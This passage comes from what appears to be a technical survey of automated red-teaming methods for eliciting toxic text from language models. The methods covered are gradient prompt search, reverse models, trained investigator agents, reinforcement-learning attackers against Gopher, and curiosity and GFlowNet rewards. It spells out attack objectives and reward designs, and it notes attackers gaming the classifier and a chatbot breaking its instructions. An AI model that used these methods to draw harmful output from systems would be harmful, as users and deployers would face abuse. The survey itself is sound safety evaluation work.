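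Greedy decoding can't produce more outputs than there are prompts. There are 50,257² two-token prompts, about 2.5 billion, and 50,257³ three-token outputs, about 127 trillion, so two-token prompts can reach at most one in 50,257 of the possible three-token outputs. Real toxic comments are much more likely than random strings of tokens, so the chance that some two-token prompt produces one is higher than this.

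Prompts of three or more tokens are numerous enough, but greedy decoding still excludes some outputs, because every output token has to be the most probable one at its position. A comment with an odd misspelling may never meet this condition, since the normal spelling is more probable unless the context already contains the misspelling. The ban on shared tokens excludes most such contexts.

A failed search can thus mean that no prompt exists, that one exists only at another length, or that the program missed it. Repeating the run helps to tell these apart, but less than it would if ARCA had a 58 percent chance per run on every reachable comment. In that case, five runs would all fail only 1.3 percent of the time, and five failures would be strong evidence that there is no prompt to find. But 58 percent is an average over easy and hard comments, and for a comment with a 5 percent chance per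 run, five runs all fail 77 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues list proving that a model lacks a failure, rather than just not finding one, among the problems they leave unsolved.

Even a proof that no prompt exists would only cover greedy decoding, since sampling can produce comments that greedy decoding never reaches.

### What a found prompt is worth

Successes are more reliable, since anyone with the model can repeat them. But a success covers only the first one to three tokens the model writes, so the full text may not be toxic. Annotators had labeled "pig" toxic as a standalone comment, and the search found that GPT-2 writes it after "guinea". The search also found that GPT-2 writes "losers" after "winners and". An automatic count includes both as successful elicitations of toxic text.

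Other pairs are clearly harmful. Some of the prompts that Jones and colleagues print mention a nationality or an ethnic group and lead to an insult against it. Others are fairly innocent fragments that lead to swearing. To get more readable prompts for these examples, they changed the objective to favor likely text and in some runs fixed the opening words. They then chose which pairs to discuss.

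The plain search, by contrast, often finds prompts that are themselves toxic. Of the ten randomly chosen prompts that the paper prints for GPT-2, at least seven contain a swearword, a slur or an insult, as do about half of the ten for GPT-J. The objective does not reward harmless prompts, and toxic words in a prompt make toxic output more likely, as Gehman and colleagues had found with prompts from the web. Many of the successes therefore show only that GPT-2 continues toxic text with more toxic text.

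### One hundred senators

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless targets, the names of the 100 U.S. senators serving in October 2022. They ran it once with all tokens allowed in the prompt and once with lowercase tokens only, because many meaningless solutions were lists of capitalized words. The table gives the share of successful runs, averaged over the prompt lengths.

| Model and allowed prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
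|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never got above 5 percent. The advantage of averaging is larger with lowercase prompts, where fewer tokens are available and a poor ranking probably does more harm. Since the targets have nothing to do with toxicity, the test also supports the view that ARCA is a better optimizer in general, not just better at finding insults.

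Some prompts led to factual errors. One describes a senator from Oklahoma, and GPT-2 completes it with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Others led to outdated facts, such as Rick Scott as governor of Florida. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before Tommy Tuberville entered the Senate, and the prompt the search found for his name is about a football coach in Cincinnati, a job he once held.

I would be careful with the word "error" here.

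The search keeps any fragment that leads to the target name, whether or not the pairing is true, and Jones and colleagues picked out the false pairings afterwards. A model may complete a fragment, such as a state, an office and an unrelated word, with the wrong senator and still answer a plain question correctly.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

An auditor can't run a gradient search on a closed model, but could search on an open one and hope the prompts also work on the closed one. Jones and colleagues tried this with 100 random three-token prompts that make GPT-2 write a two-token toxic comment. They gave the prompts to the davinci-002 version of GPT-3, which was available only through OpenAI's service. Four prompts produced the same comment as in GPT-2, and half produced the same first token. The researchers read the outputs and judged 21 of the 100 toxic.

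The experiment has no control group, so the 21 percent is hard to interpret. Many of the prompts probably contained insults, and ordinary three-word hostile fragments might have worked as well. The match on the first token is better evidence of transfer, since a chance match is less likely across GPT-3's whole vocabulary, but a comparison with random prompts would still help. The exact comment mostly failed to transfer, so a search on GPT-2 would tell an auditor little about whether a closed model writes one particular sentence.

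### Models that read backwards

A prompt search starts from scratch for every target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to suggest prompts directly. They reversed the order of the tokens in its training text, so it learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given a toxic sentence, the model writes text that could have come before it. A beam search then uses these suggestions to find prefixes after which an ordinary model is likely to write the sentence.

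The reverse model had 160 million parameters, the same size as the model under test, an open base model called Pythia-160m. Pfau and colleagues compared it with GCG, a gradient search that became well known in 2023 as an attack on chat models. GCG also ranks tokens by the gradient at the current token, but it then tests random swaps at many positions and makes the best swap. The reverse model's prefixes gave the toxic continuations a higher probability than GCG's did, and they also worked better when transferred to Llama 2, a larger model from Meta.

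We can't tell from these results whether a reverse model would beat ARCA. Pfau and colleagues measured the probability of the toxic text, while Jones and colleagues counted exact greedy completions, and a prompt can give the text a relatively high probability without making it the greedy completion.

A reverse model also looks for something slightly different. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | o) = p(o | x) · p(x) / p(o).

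Gradient search maximizes p(o | x). A reverse model estimates p(x | o), which also depends on how common the prompt is. Suppose prompt A gives the output a probability of 0.5 but occurs in text with probability 10⁻¹², while prompt B gives it a probability of 0.01 and occurs with probability 10⁻⁸. Gradient search would choose A, but a perfect reverse model would rate B 200 times as likely as A. This is probably why Pfau and colleagues could describe their method as finding natural-language prompts, whereas gradient search often returns gibberish.

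Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the gibberish comes from leaving out p(x). Many prompts can make an answer likely, and without p(x) nothing steers the search toward a readable one. They tested this on 371 question-answer pairs with a small Llama model they had fine-tuned to answer questions. Plain GCG found ten-token prompts that often made the answer more probable than the real question did, but the prompts were very improbable as text. Their method starts with a question from a reverse model, then makes random edits and accepts or rejects them according to p(o | x) · p(x). Its prompts read more naturally than those of the gradient methods and made the answer slightly less probable than the real question did. The test used neither a base model nor toxic text, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show that it holds for GPT-2.

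Reverse models have since become much larger. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens. They used the models to choose between answers to mathematics problems, not to look for toxic text.

### Training a model to propose prompts

A reverse model learns what usually comes before a sentence in human text, which may not be what leads a particular model to write it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model, which they call an investigator, to write prompts for a particular target model. Several of them work at Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. In their base-model experiment, the target was Llama-3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, before any instruction training, and the investigator started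 from the same model.

1. The researchers take a million passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and let the target model continue each one greedily. They train the investigator to write the passage when it sees the continuation.
2. The investigator writes five prompts for each of many target strings. The researchers pair these prompts up and train the investigator to prefer whichever prompt of a pair gives the string the higher probability. This kind of training is called direct preference optimization.
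3. They repeat the second step three more times, each time with a penalty on prompts that the earlier versions would already write, and combine all the versions.

The first step runs the target model forward from a known prompt, which is easy. Because the model wrote the continuation after that prompt, there is no need to search for a prompt that leads to it.

Li and colleagues built their test the same way. They took 4,096 other passages of 64 tokens, let the target model continue each one greedily, and used the continuations as target strings. Every target therefore has at least one prompt that produces it, so a failure means the investigator missed a prompt that exists. In the experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J, a failure could also mean that no such prompt existed. However, the targets in Li and colleagues' test are text the model writes readily. Toxic comments written by people, such as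 those Jones and colleagues used, include harder cases.

The second step raised the average log-probability score of the target strings from −1.23 to −0.92, but it made the prompts less varied, lowering their entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. The investigator had learned to copy the target into the prompt. For a target text about the red panda, it wrote a prompt that was nearly the same text, which the model then repeated. Jones and colleagues had banned such copying. Li and colleagues discouraged it with the penalty in the third step, and later versions of the investigator listed facts about the animal or wrote the opening of an article about it. The combined investigator had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts scored −0.53, better than the −0.62 from the second step alone.

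These strings were ordinary web text. For harmful text, Li and colleagues used 574 threatening or abusive strings and counted a success when greedy decoding produced the exact string. The investigator succeeded on 2.6 percent of them after the first step. After the second, it succeeded on 98.8 percent, taking the best of 25 prompts for each string. They compare this with GCG's 57 percent success rate, but warn that the GCG figure was measured on Llama 2 with a different selection of strings.

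The 98.8 percent is weaker evidence about a base model than it looks. The prompts Li and colleagues print contain the harmful string itself, along with an instruction to reply with only that string. All of them would fail Jones and colleagues' rule against shared tokens. Such prompts also suit a model trained to follow instructions, and Li and colleagues identify the target in this experiment only as Llama-3.1 8B, without the remark about instruction training that they make for the web-text test.

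Training an investigator takes eight graphics processors, while ARCA handles one short comment in seconds on a single processor. The investigator is worth training when there are many targets, because it can write prompts for a new string without another search. After too many rounds of the second training step, however, the prompts succeeded far less often and the investigator began to produce gibberish.

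## A classifier's score as the reward: the Gopher chatbot

Every search described so far needed toxic sentences as targets. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a classifier's score instead. One language model wrote questions, another answered them, and the classifier scored each answer for offensiveness. They then trained the question writer, here called the attacker, to raise the average score.

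### A base model with a chatbot's script

The target was Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters, which had only learned to predict the next token. According to DeepMind's paper *Scaling Language Models* (2021), it responded to a plain question with text such as a first-person story or more questions. To turn it into a chatbot, DeepMind's researchers wrote a prompt that introduces Gopher as a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and then gives a sample conversation. The user's question goes at the end, and Gopher continues the text with a reply.

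The prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the chatbot is still a base model. Without the prompt, larger models in the Gopher family wrote more toxic continuations, but with the prompt, toxicity tended to fall slightly as model size increased. The prompt is not a reliable safeguard, though, because in some replies to Perez and colleagues' questions, the chatbot mentioned its instructions and then broke them.

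With d for the dialogue prompt, x for the question, o for the reply and r for the classifier's score, the objective is

maximize over θ: the average of r(x, o), with x sampled from p_θ(x) and o sampled from p(o | d, x).

Here θ stands for the weights of the attacker, which was another copy of Gopher without the chatbot prompt. The search therefore produces a model that can write any number of questions, whereas the searches by Wallace and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues each returned a single string.

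### The classifier

A reply such as "yes, of course" can be harmless or offensive depending on the question, so the classifier has to read both. Perez and colleagues found that Perspective, which ignored the conversation, was inaccurate here. As the classifier, they trained a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had built this dataset in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* by paying crowdworkers to goad chatbots into offensive replies. It has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. Annotators labeled about 40 percent of the messages offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots.

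The classifier returns a probability r that a message is offensive, and Perez and colleagues counted a reply as offensive if r was 0.5 or more. The classifier agreed with the human labels 84.5 percent of the time, against 85.1 percent for Xu and colleagues' classifier. Perez and colleagues preferred their own because it had a higher F1 score, 87.5 against 80.8, but the two scores are probably for different classes of message. With an accuracy of 84.5 percent, an F1 of 87.5 is possible only if the class being scored makes up at least 54 percent of the messages, and only 36 percent of the test messages are offensive. The 87.5 is probably the F1 for harmless messages, and the two classifiers are about equally good.

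The classifier had also learned to associate a message's position with offensiveness. The crowdworker always spoke first in the training conversations, so odd-numbered messages were offensive far more often than even-numbered ones. As a result, the classifier flagged the attacker's opening questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. Perez and colleagues fixed this by adding a "Hello" message before each question, which moved the question to an even position.

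### Four ways to write questions

The four methods build on one another.

1. **Zero-shot generation.** The attacker continues a prompt that looks like the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Perez and colleagues sampled 500,000 different questions this way.
2. **Few-shot generation.** The list now starts with five of the zero-shot questions. The program picks them at random with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the score of the reply that the question drew. A question with a score of 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.1.
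3. **Supervised learning.** Perez and colleagues train the attacker to write the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies. They go through these questions only once, to keep the attacker from memorizing them.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised model, the attacker writes new questions and the training makes the successful ones more likely.

One step of the reinforcement learning goes as follows.

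1. The attacker writes a batch of 16 questions.
2. The chatbot answers each question, and the classifier gives the answer a score r.
3. The program turns the score into a reward, R = −log(1 − r). Text without a question mark gets −3.
4. An extra part of the attacker network predicts the reward from the question. The program raises the probability of questions that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse, in proportion to the difference.

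The update needs only the gradient of the attacker's own log-probability, log p_θ(x), weighted by the reward, so it works even though gradients can't pass back from the classifier's score through sampled text. The method can therefore be used on a chatbot that the researchers can query but not inspect.

Perez and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing the average of r, but the reward is −log(1 − r), and its average can rank questions differently. The reward is 0.69 for a score of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Suppose question A always draws a reply that scores 0.5, while question B draws a reply that scores 0.99 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. A has the higher average score (0.5 against 0.3), but B has the higher average reward (1.4 against 0.69). The training therefore favors questions that sometimes draw a reply that scores close to 1.

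### The penalty for drifting

The average reward is highest when the attacker puts all its probability on the single best question, so nothing in the objective rewards having more than one. To prevent such a collapse, Perez and colleagues penalized the attacker for moving away from the model it started from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, p for the attacker and q for the starting model:

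KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v.

If the starting model gives a word a probability of 1 percent and the attacker raises it to 20 percent, lowering the other words' probabilities in proportion, the divergence is 0.43. Raising it to 80 percent gives 3.2. The training loss weights the divergence penalty by α and the reinforcement-learning term by 1 − α.

Small changes in α matter a great deal. In an idealized version, where training reaches the exact optimum, the attacker's probability for a question is proportional to

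q(x) · exp(R(x) · (1 − α)/α).

For a question that always draws a reply scoring 0.99, the exponential is 1,000 at α = 0.4 and about 46,000 at α = 0.3. If one in a thousand of the starting model's questions were like this and the rest got zero reward, such questions would make up half of the output at α = 0.4 and 98 percent at α = 0.3. Real training rescales the rewards and stops short of the optimum, so these figures only illustrate how sharply the mix of questions can shift.

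### From 3.7 to 42 percent

The 500,000 zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7 percent). To compare the methods, Perez and colleagues took 2,598 questions from each, the number available in the crowdworkers' collection. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares each question's wording with that of 1,000 others. A higher score means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
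|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and a typical offensive answer was that it would spy on people. Some of the questions printed in the paper use the word twice and barely make sense.

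Many readers would call a wish to spy on people creepy rather than toxic. The 42.3 percent comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so finding texts that the classifier misjudges would also raise it. Later searches ran into this problem.

The table also shows that the attacker doesn't succeed only by insulting the chatbot. At α = 0.3, 18.9 percent of the questions were offensive themselves. Even if all of these drew offensive replies, the harmless questions must account for the other 23.4 percentage points, so at least 29 percent of the harmless questions succeeded. The success rate for harmless questions was at most 3.8 percent in the zero-shot set and about 5 percent in the crowdworkers' set.

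Few-shot generation can elicit more offensive replies without making the questions less varied, but more of the questions become offensive too. Perez and colleagues tested this with a smaller attacker of 7 billion parameters, giving the classifier's score increasing weight when choosing the few-shot examples. Offensive replies rose from 5.4 to 13.4 percent, while Self-BLEU, which measures similarity among the questions, stayed around 33. Offensive questions rose from 6.8 to 36.1 percent.

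### What an auditor gets from each

The 42 percent rate estimates how often a hostile user could get an offensive reply after finding this one weakness. It is a poor guide to how often users in general will meet one, because no group of users asks mostly about invisibility. The zero-shot rate of 3.7 percent is closer to an estimate for ordinary conversation, though it covers questions written by Gopher rather than by people.

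Plain sampling is also informative when it finds no harmful replies. Perez and colleagues note that such a result is evidence of low risk on the kind of questions tested. If 500,000 independently sampled questions had drawn no harmful replies, we could be 95 percent confident that the true rate for such questions was below about six in a million. A reinforcement-learning run that finds nothing gives no such bound, because the training may have failed.

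An auditor needs many different failures to find out what is wrong with a model. Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 zero-shot failures into 100 groups by wording. Questions in one group imagined bad behavior without consequences, such as what the chatbot would steal if it could get away with it. Questions in another group asked about embarrassing moments and drew vulgar answers. Perez and colleagues also looked for phrases that often appear in offensive replies. One phrase led them to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training text, so a developer could delete it before training the next model. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 never occur in the crowdworkers' collection.

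The same questions can also reveal other harms. Perez and colleagues checked the replies to the 500,000 questions for copied text and found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. An attacker trained on the offensiveness score would probably have found fewer, since most of its questions would have been about one subject.

If the developer fixed the invisibility problem, about 570 of the 2,598 questions at α = 0.3 would still be useful. If those 570 succeed as often as the rest, they would draw about 240 offensive replies, compared with about 96 from all 2,598 zero-shot questions. So reinforcement learning might still find more failures per question, but many of the failures would be alike. The stronger penalty of α = 0.4 was a reasonable compromise, because its questions were about as varied as the crowdworkers' and drew offensive replies slightly more often.

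Later work on chat models found the same trade-off between success and variety. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a small version of Google's Gemma. The attacker ended up writing nearly identical prompts, which succeeded 98 percent of the time on that model and 91 percent on one other, but never on the other nine models tested. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers succeeded more often than the untrained model, but the untrained model's successes were slightly more varied on average. Several researchers have since added rewards for variety.

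### A replication that depended on its starting point

*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment with small public models. The attacker was GPT-2 Large and the target was BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. BlenderBot isn't strictly a base model, because Facebook had trained it further on conversations. Xu and colleagues had trained the classifier partly on their adversarial conversations, and the reward was three times the one used for Gopher.

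They ran the whole sequence twice, once starting from the zero-shot questions and once from the few-shot questions. The table gives the share of offensive replies after each stage.

| Starting questions | Before training | After supervised learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.67% | 3.71% | 4.15% |
| Few-shot | 14.7% | 42.05% | 68.91% |

Most of the difference existed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then added 27 points to the few-shot start and less than half a point to the zero-shot start. The smaller gain could be chance, since Srivastava and colleagues report no repeated runs. Two other dialogue models showed the same pattern.

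An auditor who ran only the zero-shot version might have concluded that BlenderBot rarely gives offensive replies. But a zero-shot start doesn't always fail, as the Gopher attacker also started from zero-shot questions and reached 42 percent. That attacker was a far larger model, and its supervised stage had reached 8.7 percent, more than twice the 3.71 percent here.

The starting point also influenced what the attacker found. The few-shot questions already contained one sexual word unusually often, and after reinforcement learning the word appeared in 83 percent of the questions. Srivastava and colleagues concede that such questions are no use for finding gender bias or racial prejudice.

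### Why rare successes give little guidance

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce questions the attacker tries. If 3.71 percent of questions succeed, 55 percent of batches of 16 have no success. If 42.05 percent succeed, almost every batch has at least one. If one question in 10,000 succeeds, 99.8 percent of batches have none, and the attacker has to learn from differences among failures.

Harmless replies still earn slightly different rewards, because the classifier returns a probability rather than a yes or no. But a harmless reply may score 0.01 instead of 0.001 merely because it mentions a sensitive subject, and this raises its reward by only 0.009, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3.

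The likelihood of a fixed target sentence can guide a search even when the model rarely produces toxic replies. Suppose a change to the prompt makes a toxic reply a hundred times as likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The log-likelihood of that reply rises by 4.6, and it would rise by the same amount from one in a trillion. A search that samples replies and scores them with a classifier will almost always get harmless text both before and after the change, so the scores give it almost no direction. However, a classifier can reward toxic replies that nobody thought to write down as targets.

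The problem gets worse as models get harder to attack. Lee and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards are why one of their methods did well on GPT-2 but much worse on chat models with safety training. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem. Against the most resistant models, almost every attempt earns zero, so the attacker has nothing to learn from. Gopher with a prompt was a much easier target, since 3.7 percent of the attacker's questions succeeded even before it was trained.

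### Fluent questions and their price

Perez and colleagues wanted their questions to be well-formed English. They argue that such questions represent failures that users might meet, whereas nobody would type the 2019 trigger. They also argue that fluent questions show where and why a model fails. For example, a group of questions about acting without consequences suggests a fix like adding examples to the chatbot's prompt in which it rejects the premise, which a string of word fragments doesn't. Fluent questions are also easy to steer, since changing the heading of the list gives questions on another subject.

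The argument is strong for an auditor who cares about ordinary users, though it slightly understates how useful triggers are. The 2019 trigger pointed to something systematic, because it worked with the names of many other groups. But it took separate experiments to learn this, while a reader can see the pattern in the invisibility questions just by reading them.

Apart from the question mark, the reward does not measure fluency. The questions stay readable because the attacker starts as a language model and the penalty holds it near its starting point. The penalty also limits what the attacker can find. In the idealized formula above, a nonsense string with a probability of 10⁻²⁵ under the starting model would still have a probability below 10⁻²⁰ after training at α = 0.3, even if it always drew a reply scoring 0.99, so in practice the attacker would never write it.

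Fluent questions on unusual subjects are also hard to find. Perez and colleagues warn that a language model's biases make it ask about some groups and topics more than others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. Even a few failures on a rare subject may deserve attention, because real users might raise it much more often than the attacker does.

A hostile user has no reason to write fluent English and, as Perez and colleagues point out, needs only one successful attack. Developers can compute gradients through their own model, which outsiders usually can't, but the Gopher experiment didn't use them. Perez and colleagues recommend developing methods that use this access to find realistic prompts.

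## Rewarding variety as well as toxicity: GPT-2-XL and later searches

The Gopher attacker's repeated prompts about invisibility are an example of mode collapse, in which a trained prompt generator comes to write near-copies of one prompt. Later experiments rewarded the attacker for variety or changed the training so that repetition stopped working.

### A classifier made from GPT-2-XL's own sentences

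Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced a reward for variety in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, which addresses how to audit a model before anyone has a classifier for the harm. They argue that a search adds little once a good classifier exists, since the developer could use the classifier to filter the training data or the outputs. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, think that filtering outputs is usually impractical. If an output fails the filter, the model has to generate another, which takes more computing time, and perhaps none will pass. Filtering outputs also doesn't identify the prompts that cause the harmful ones.

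The target was GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps.

1. GPT-2-XL wrote text without a prompt, and the researchers split it into 80,000 sentences. They sampled whole paragraphs because sampling single sentences would have favored the kind that open a text.
2. An existing toxicity classifier labeled the sentences, standing in for a human reader. A sentence counted as toxic if it scored 0.1 or more.
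3. The researchers trained five new classifiers on these labels. Fewer than 1 percent of the sentences were toxic, so they added paraphrases to balance the two classes.
4. They trained an attacker, which started as GPT-2 Large, to write prompts whose completions the five classifiers scored as toxic.

Fewer than 800 of the 80,000 sentences (under 1 percent) were toxic, so the five classifiers had few toxic examples to learn from. On sentences held back from training, they recognized more than 99 percent of the harmless ones and 76 percent of the toxic ones.

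Using an existing classifier in place of a human let the auditors measure success automatically. It also meant they had a classifier from the start, so the GPT-2-XL experiment tests the procedure but not the main idea.

### Distance within a batch

The attacker's reward has two parts. One is the five classifiers' confidence that the completion is toxic. The other is the distance between the attacker's prompts within a batch. Casper and colleagues describe the reward in words, but it has roughly this form:

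reward for prompt i = s(oᵢ) + λ · the average over the other prompts j of (1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)).

Here s(oᵢ) is the classifiers' confidence about the completion, λ is a weight, and hᵢ is GPT-2-XL's embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents it as a whole. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so the distance is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for unrelated ones.

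Suppose a batch contains two copies of one prompt and one unrelated prompt. Each copy is at distance 0 from the other copy and 1 from the unrelated prompt, so it scores 0.5. The unrelated prompt scores 1. Copying therefore halves this part of the attacker's reward.

The incentive weakens quickly as the number of subjects grows. If a large batch is split evenly among k unrelated subjects, the average distance is about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two subjects, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. An attacker that already writes about ten subjects gains almost nothing from an eleventh. The reward also doesn't depend on earlier batches, so the attacker can return to the same ten subjects in every batch.

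### From under 1 percent to 31 percent

Casper and colleagues trained two attackers independently. The classifier that had stood in for the human labeled an average of 31 percent of GPT-2-XL's completions of the attackers' prompts as toxic, compared with under 1 percent of unprompted sentences.

The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's effect. The attackers wrote about men, women, homosexuality and police officers, and an ordinary sentence about these subjects might also have drawn more toxic text than no prompt. The 2019 experiment had at least tested the group name alone. The cut-off of 0.1 is also far below the usual 0.5, so text counts as toxic even if the classifier considers it up to 90 percent likely to be harmless. One of the ten completions printed as toxic mostly calls an idea silly. The 31 percent can't be compared with the 42 percent for Gopher.

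The prompts were fairly mild and the completions more offensive, so the attackers weren't just writing insults for GPT-2-XL to continue. Many of the prompts repeated words and barely made sense.

Without the distance reward, the attacker wrote prompts that consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions was toxic. This failure is stranger than that of the Gopher attacker, which collapsed onto a question that did elicit harmful text.

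The shape of the reward may explain this. Casper and colleagues say that they used the classifiers' "logit confidence", which suggests the raw score log(r/(1 − r)) rather than the probability r. On that scale, going from r = 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as going from 0.5 to 0.91. An attacker can then increase its reward by moving from one kind of harmless text to another, and it may settle there before it finds a toxic completion. The distance reward discourages this. If so, variety matters during the search as well as in the final set of prompts, because an attacker that keeps trying different prompts is more likely to find one that works.

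The evidence for the distance reward is one comparison on GPT-2-XL and a similar one on a GPT-3 model, where the aim was to elicit false statements. In the GPT-3 comparison, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical without the distance reward.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some mode collapse remained even with the reward for variety, and the prompts they print show it. All five from one attacker concern what people say to or about men and women, and all five from the other begin with the word "man". Each run settled on a different narrow family of prompts, so an auditor would probably have learned more from ten short runs than from one long one.

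### Paying for prompts unlike earlier ones

Hong and colleagues gave the attacker a memory. Their method borrows from work on robots and video games, where researchers reward a program for reaching states it hasn't seen before, and they call it curiosity-driven red teaming. With π for the attacker, π₀ for the model it started from and R(o) for the classifier's score of the output, the objective is

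maximize over π: the average of R(o) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ log π(x) + B₁(x) + B₂(x).

The KL term is the penalty for drifting that Perez and colleagues used. The term −λ log π(x), called an entropy bonus, gives a larger reward to prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, which keeps its choices random. B₁ and B₂ reward prompts that differ from all those the attacker has written since training began. B₁ is the negative of the Self-BLEU score, so it falls when a prompt shares word sequences with earlier prompts. B₂ is the negative of the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of earlier prompts, so it falls when the meaning is similar.

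If the attacker has written 900 prompts on subject A and 100 on an unrelated subject B, another prompt on A has an average similarity of 0.9 to the earlier ones, a prompt on B has 0.1, and a prompt on a new subject has 0. The reward for A has dropped, and it stays low even after the attacker stops writing about A for a while. Under the batch reward, A would have counted as new again as soon as the current batch contained no prompts on it.

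The printed formula for B₂ adds up the similarities to all earlier prompts. After 100,000 prompts, the sum would far outweigh R, which never exceeds 1. Hong and colleagues say elsewhere that the similarity terms lie between 0 and 1, so their program presumably averages them instead.

The entropy bonus alone can't prevent a collapse. In the same idealized version as for Gopher, and leaving out the novelty terms, the attacker's probability for a prompt is proportional to

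π₀(x)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp(R/(β+λ)).

With the published weights, β = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a prompt that scores 0.9 is about 9,000 times as likely as an equally fluent one that scores 0.8. Without the entropy bonus, the factor would be about 10⁴³. The bonus therefore weakens the preference for high-scoring prompts, but the best-scoring ones still dominate. Hong and colleagues' tests are consistent with this: the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning and didn't change variety in wording.

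### Curiosity on GPT-2

In the test whose target was closest to a base model, the attacker and the target were both the smallest GPT-2. The target had been trained further on film reviews, but only to predict the next token. The attacker received the first four words of a review and added a few more, and the target continued the text. Each method generated 100,000 prompts in each of three runs.

Hong and colleagues measured success as the share of all prompts written during training whose output scored above a threshold, at a range of thresholds. The scores came from the hate speech classifier that also supplied the reward. To measure variety, they drew 100 sets of 100 prompts from the successful ones and computed Self-BLEU and the distance between embeddings within each set.

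The curiosity method succeeded about as often as plain reinforcement learning at every threshold, and its successful prompts were clearly more varied on both measures. Hong and colleagues show this in charts without giving the figures. On two models trained to follow instructions, the method also succeeded more often than the other methods. They suspect that effective prompts were harder to find for these models, so exploring more helped. This explanation fits the account of the GPT-2-XL collapse above.

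They also tried the simpler remedies on GPT-2. Raising the penalty for drifting gave more variety but fewer successes, and no setting matched the curiosity method on both. Raising the attacker's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increased variety but fell well short of the curiosity method.

The comparison with Casper and colleagues is less useful. Hong and colleagues describe Casper's method as rewarding distance between the target's responses, but the 2023 Casper paper rewards distance between prompts. If Hong and colleagues implemented the method as they describe it, they tested a different one, and their finding that it elicits varied responses from repetitive prompts would be weak evidence about the original.

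Novelty rewards don't depend on success, so the attacker can earn them with harmless prompts, as long as each one is unlike the others. This happened when Lee and colleagues used the method on the chat version of Llama 2, a model with safety training. The prompts were very different from one another, with an average cosine distance of 0.85, but none succeeded. Multiplying novelty by toxicity instead of adding them would remove this incentive, but the attacker would then earn nothing before its first success. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning, and that the right values may depend on the model and the task.

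### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an attacker to find the prompts with the highest reward. Lee and colleagues instead used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, an ideal GFlowNet writes them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, while an attacker that only maximizes reward would always write the one with a reward of 6.

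With r(x, o) for the classifier's score and p₀ for the starting model, the reward is

R(x) = exp((1/β) · average of log r(x, o)) · p₀(x)^(1/γ).

The average runs over five sampled responses to the same prompt. The factor p₀(x)^(1/γ) favors prompts that read like ordinary text. Training minimizes a squared error for each prompt:

loss = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²,

where p(x) is the attacker's probability for the prompt and Z is a number that the training adjusts along with the attacker. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the proportional sampling that Lee and colleagues want. Z then has to equal the sum of all rewards, because the probabilities add up to one.

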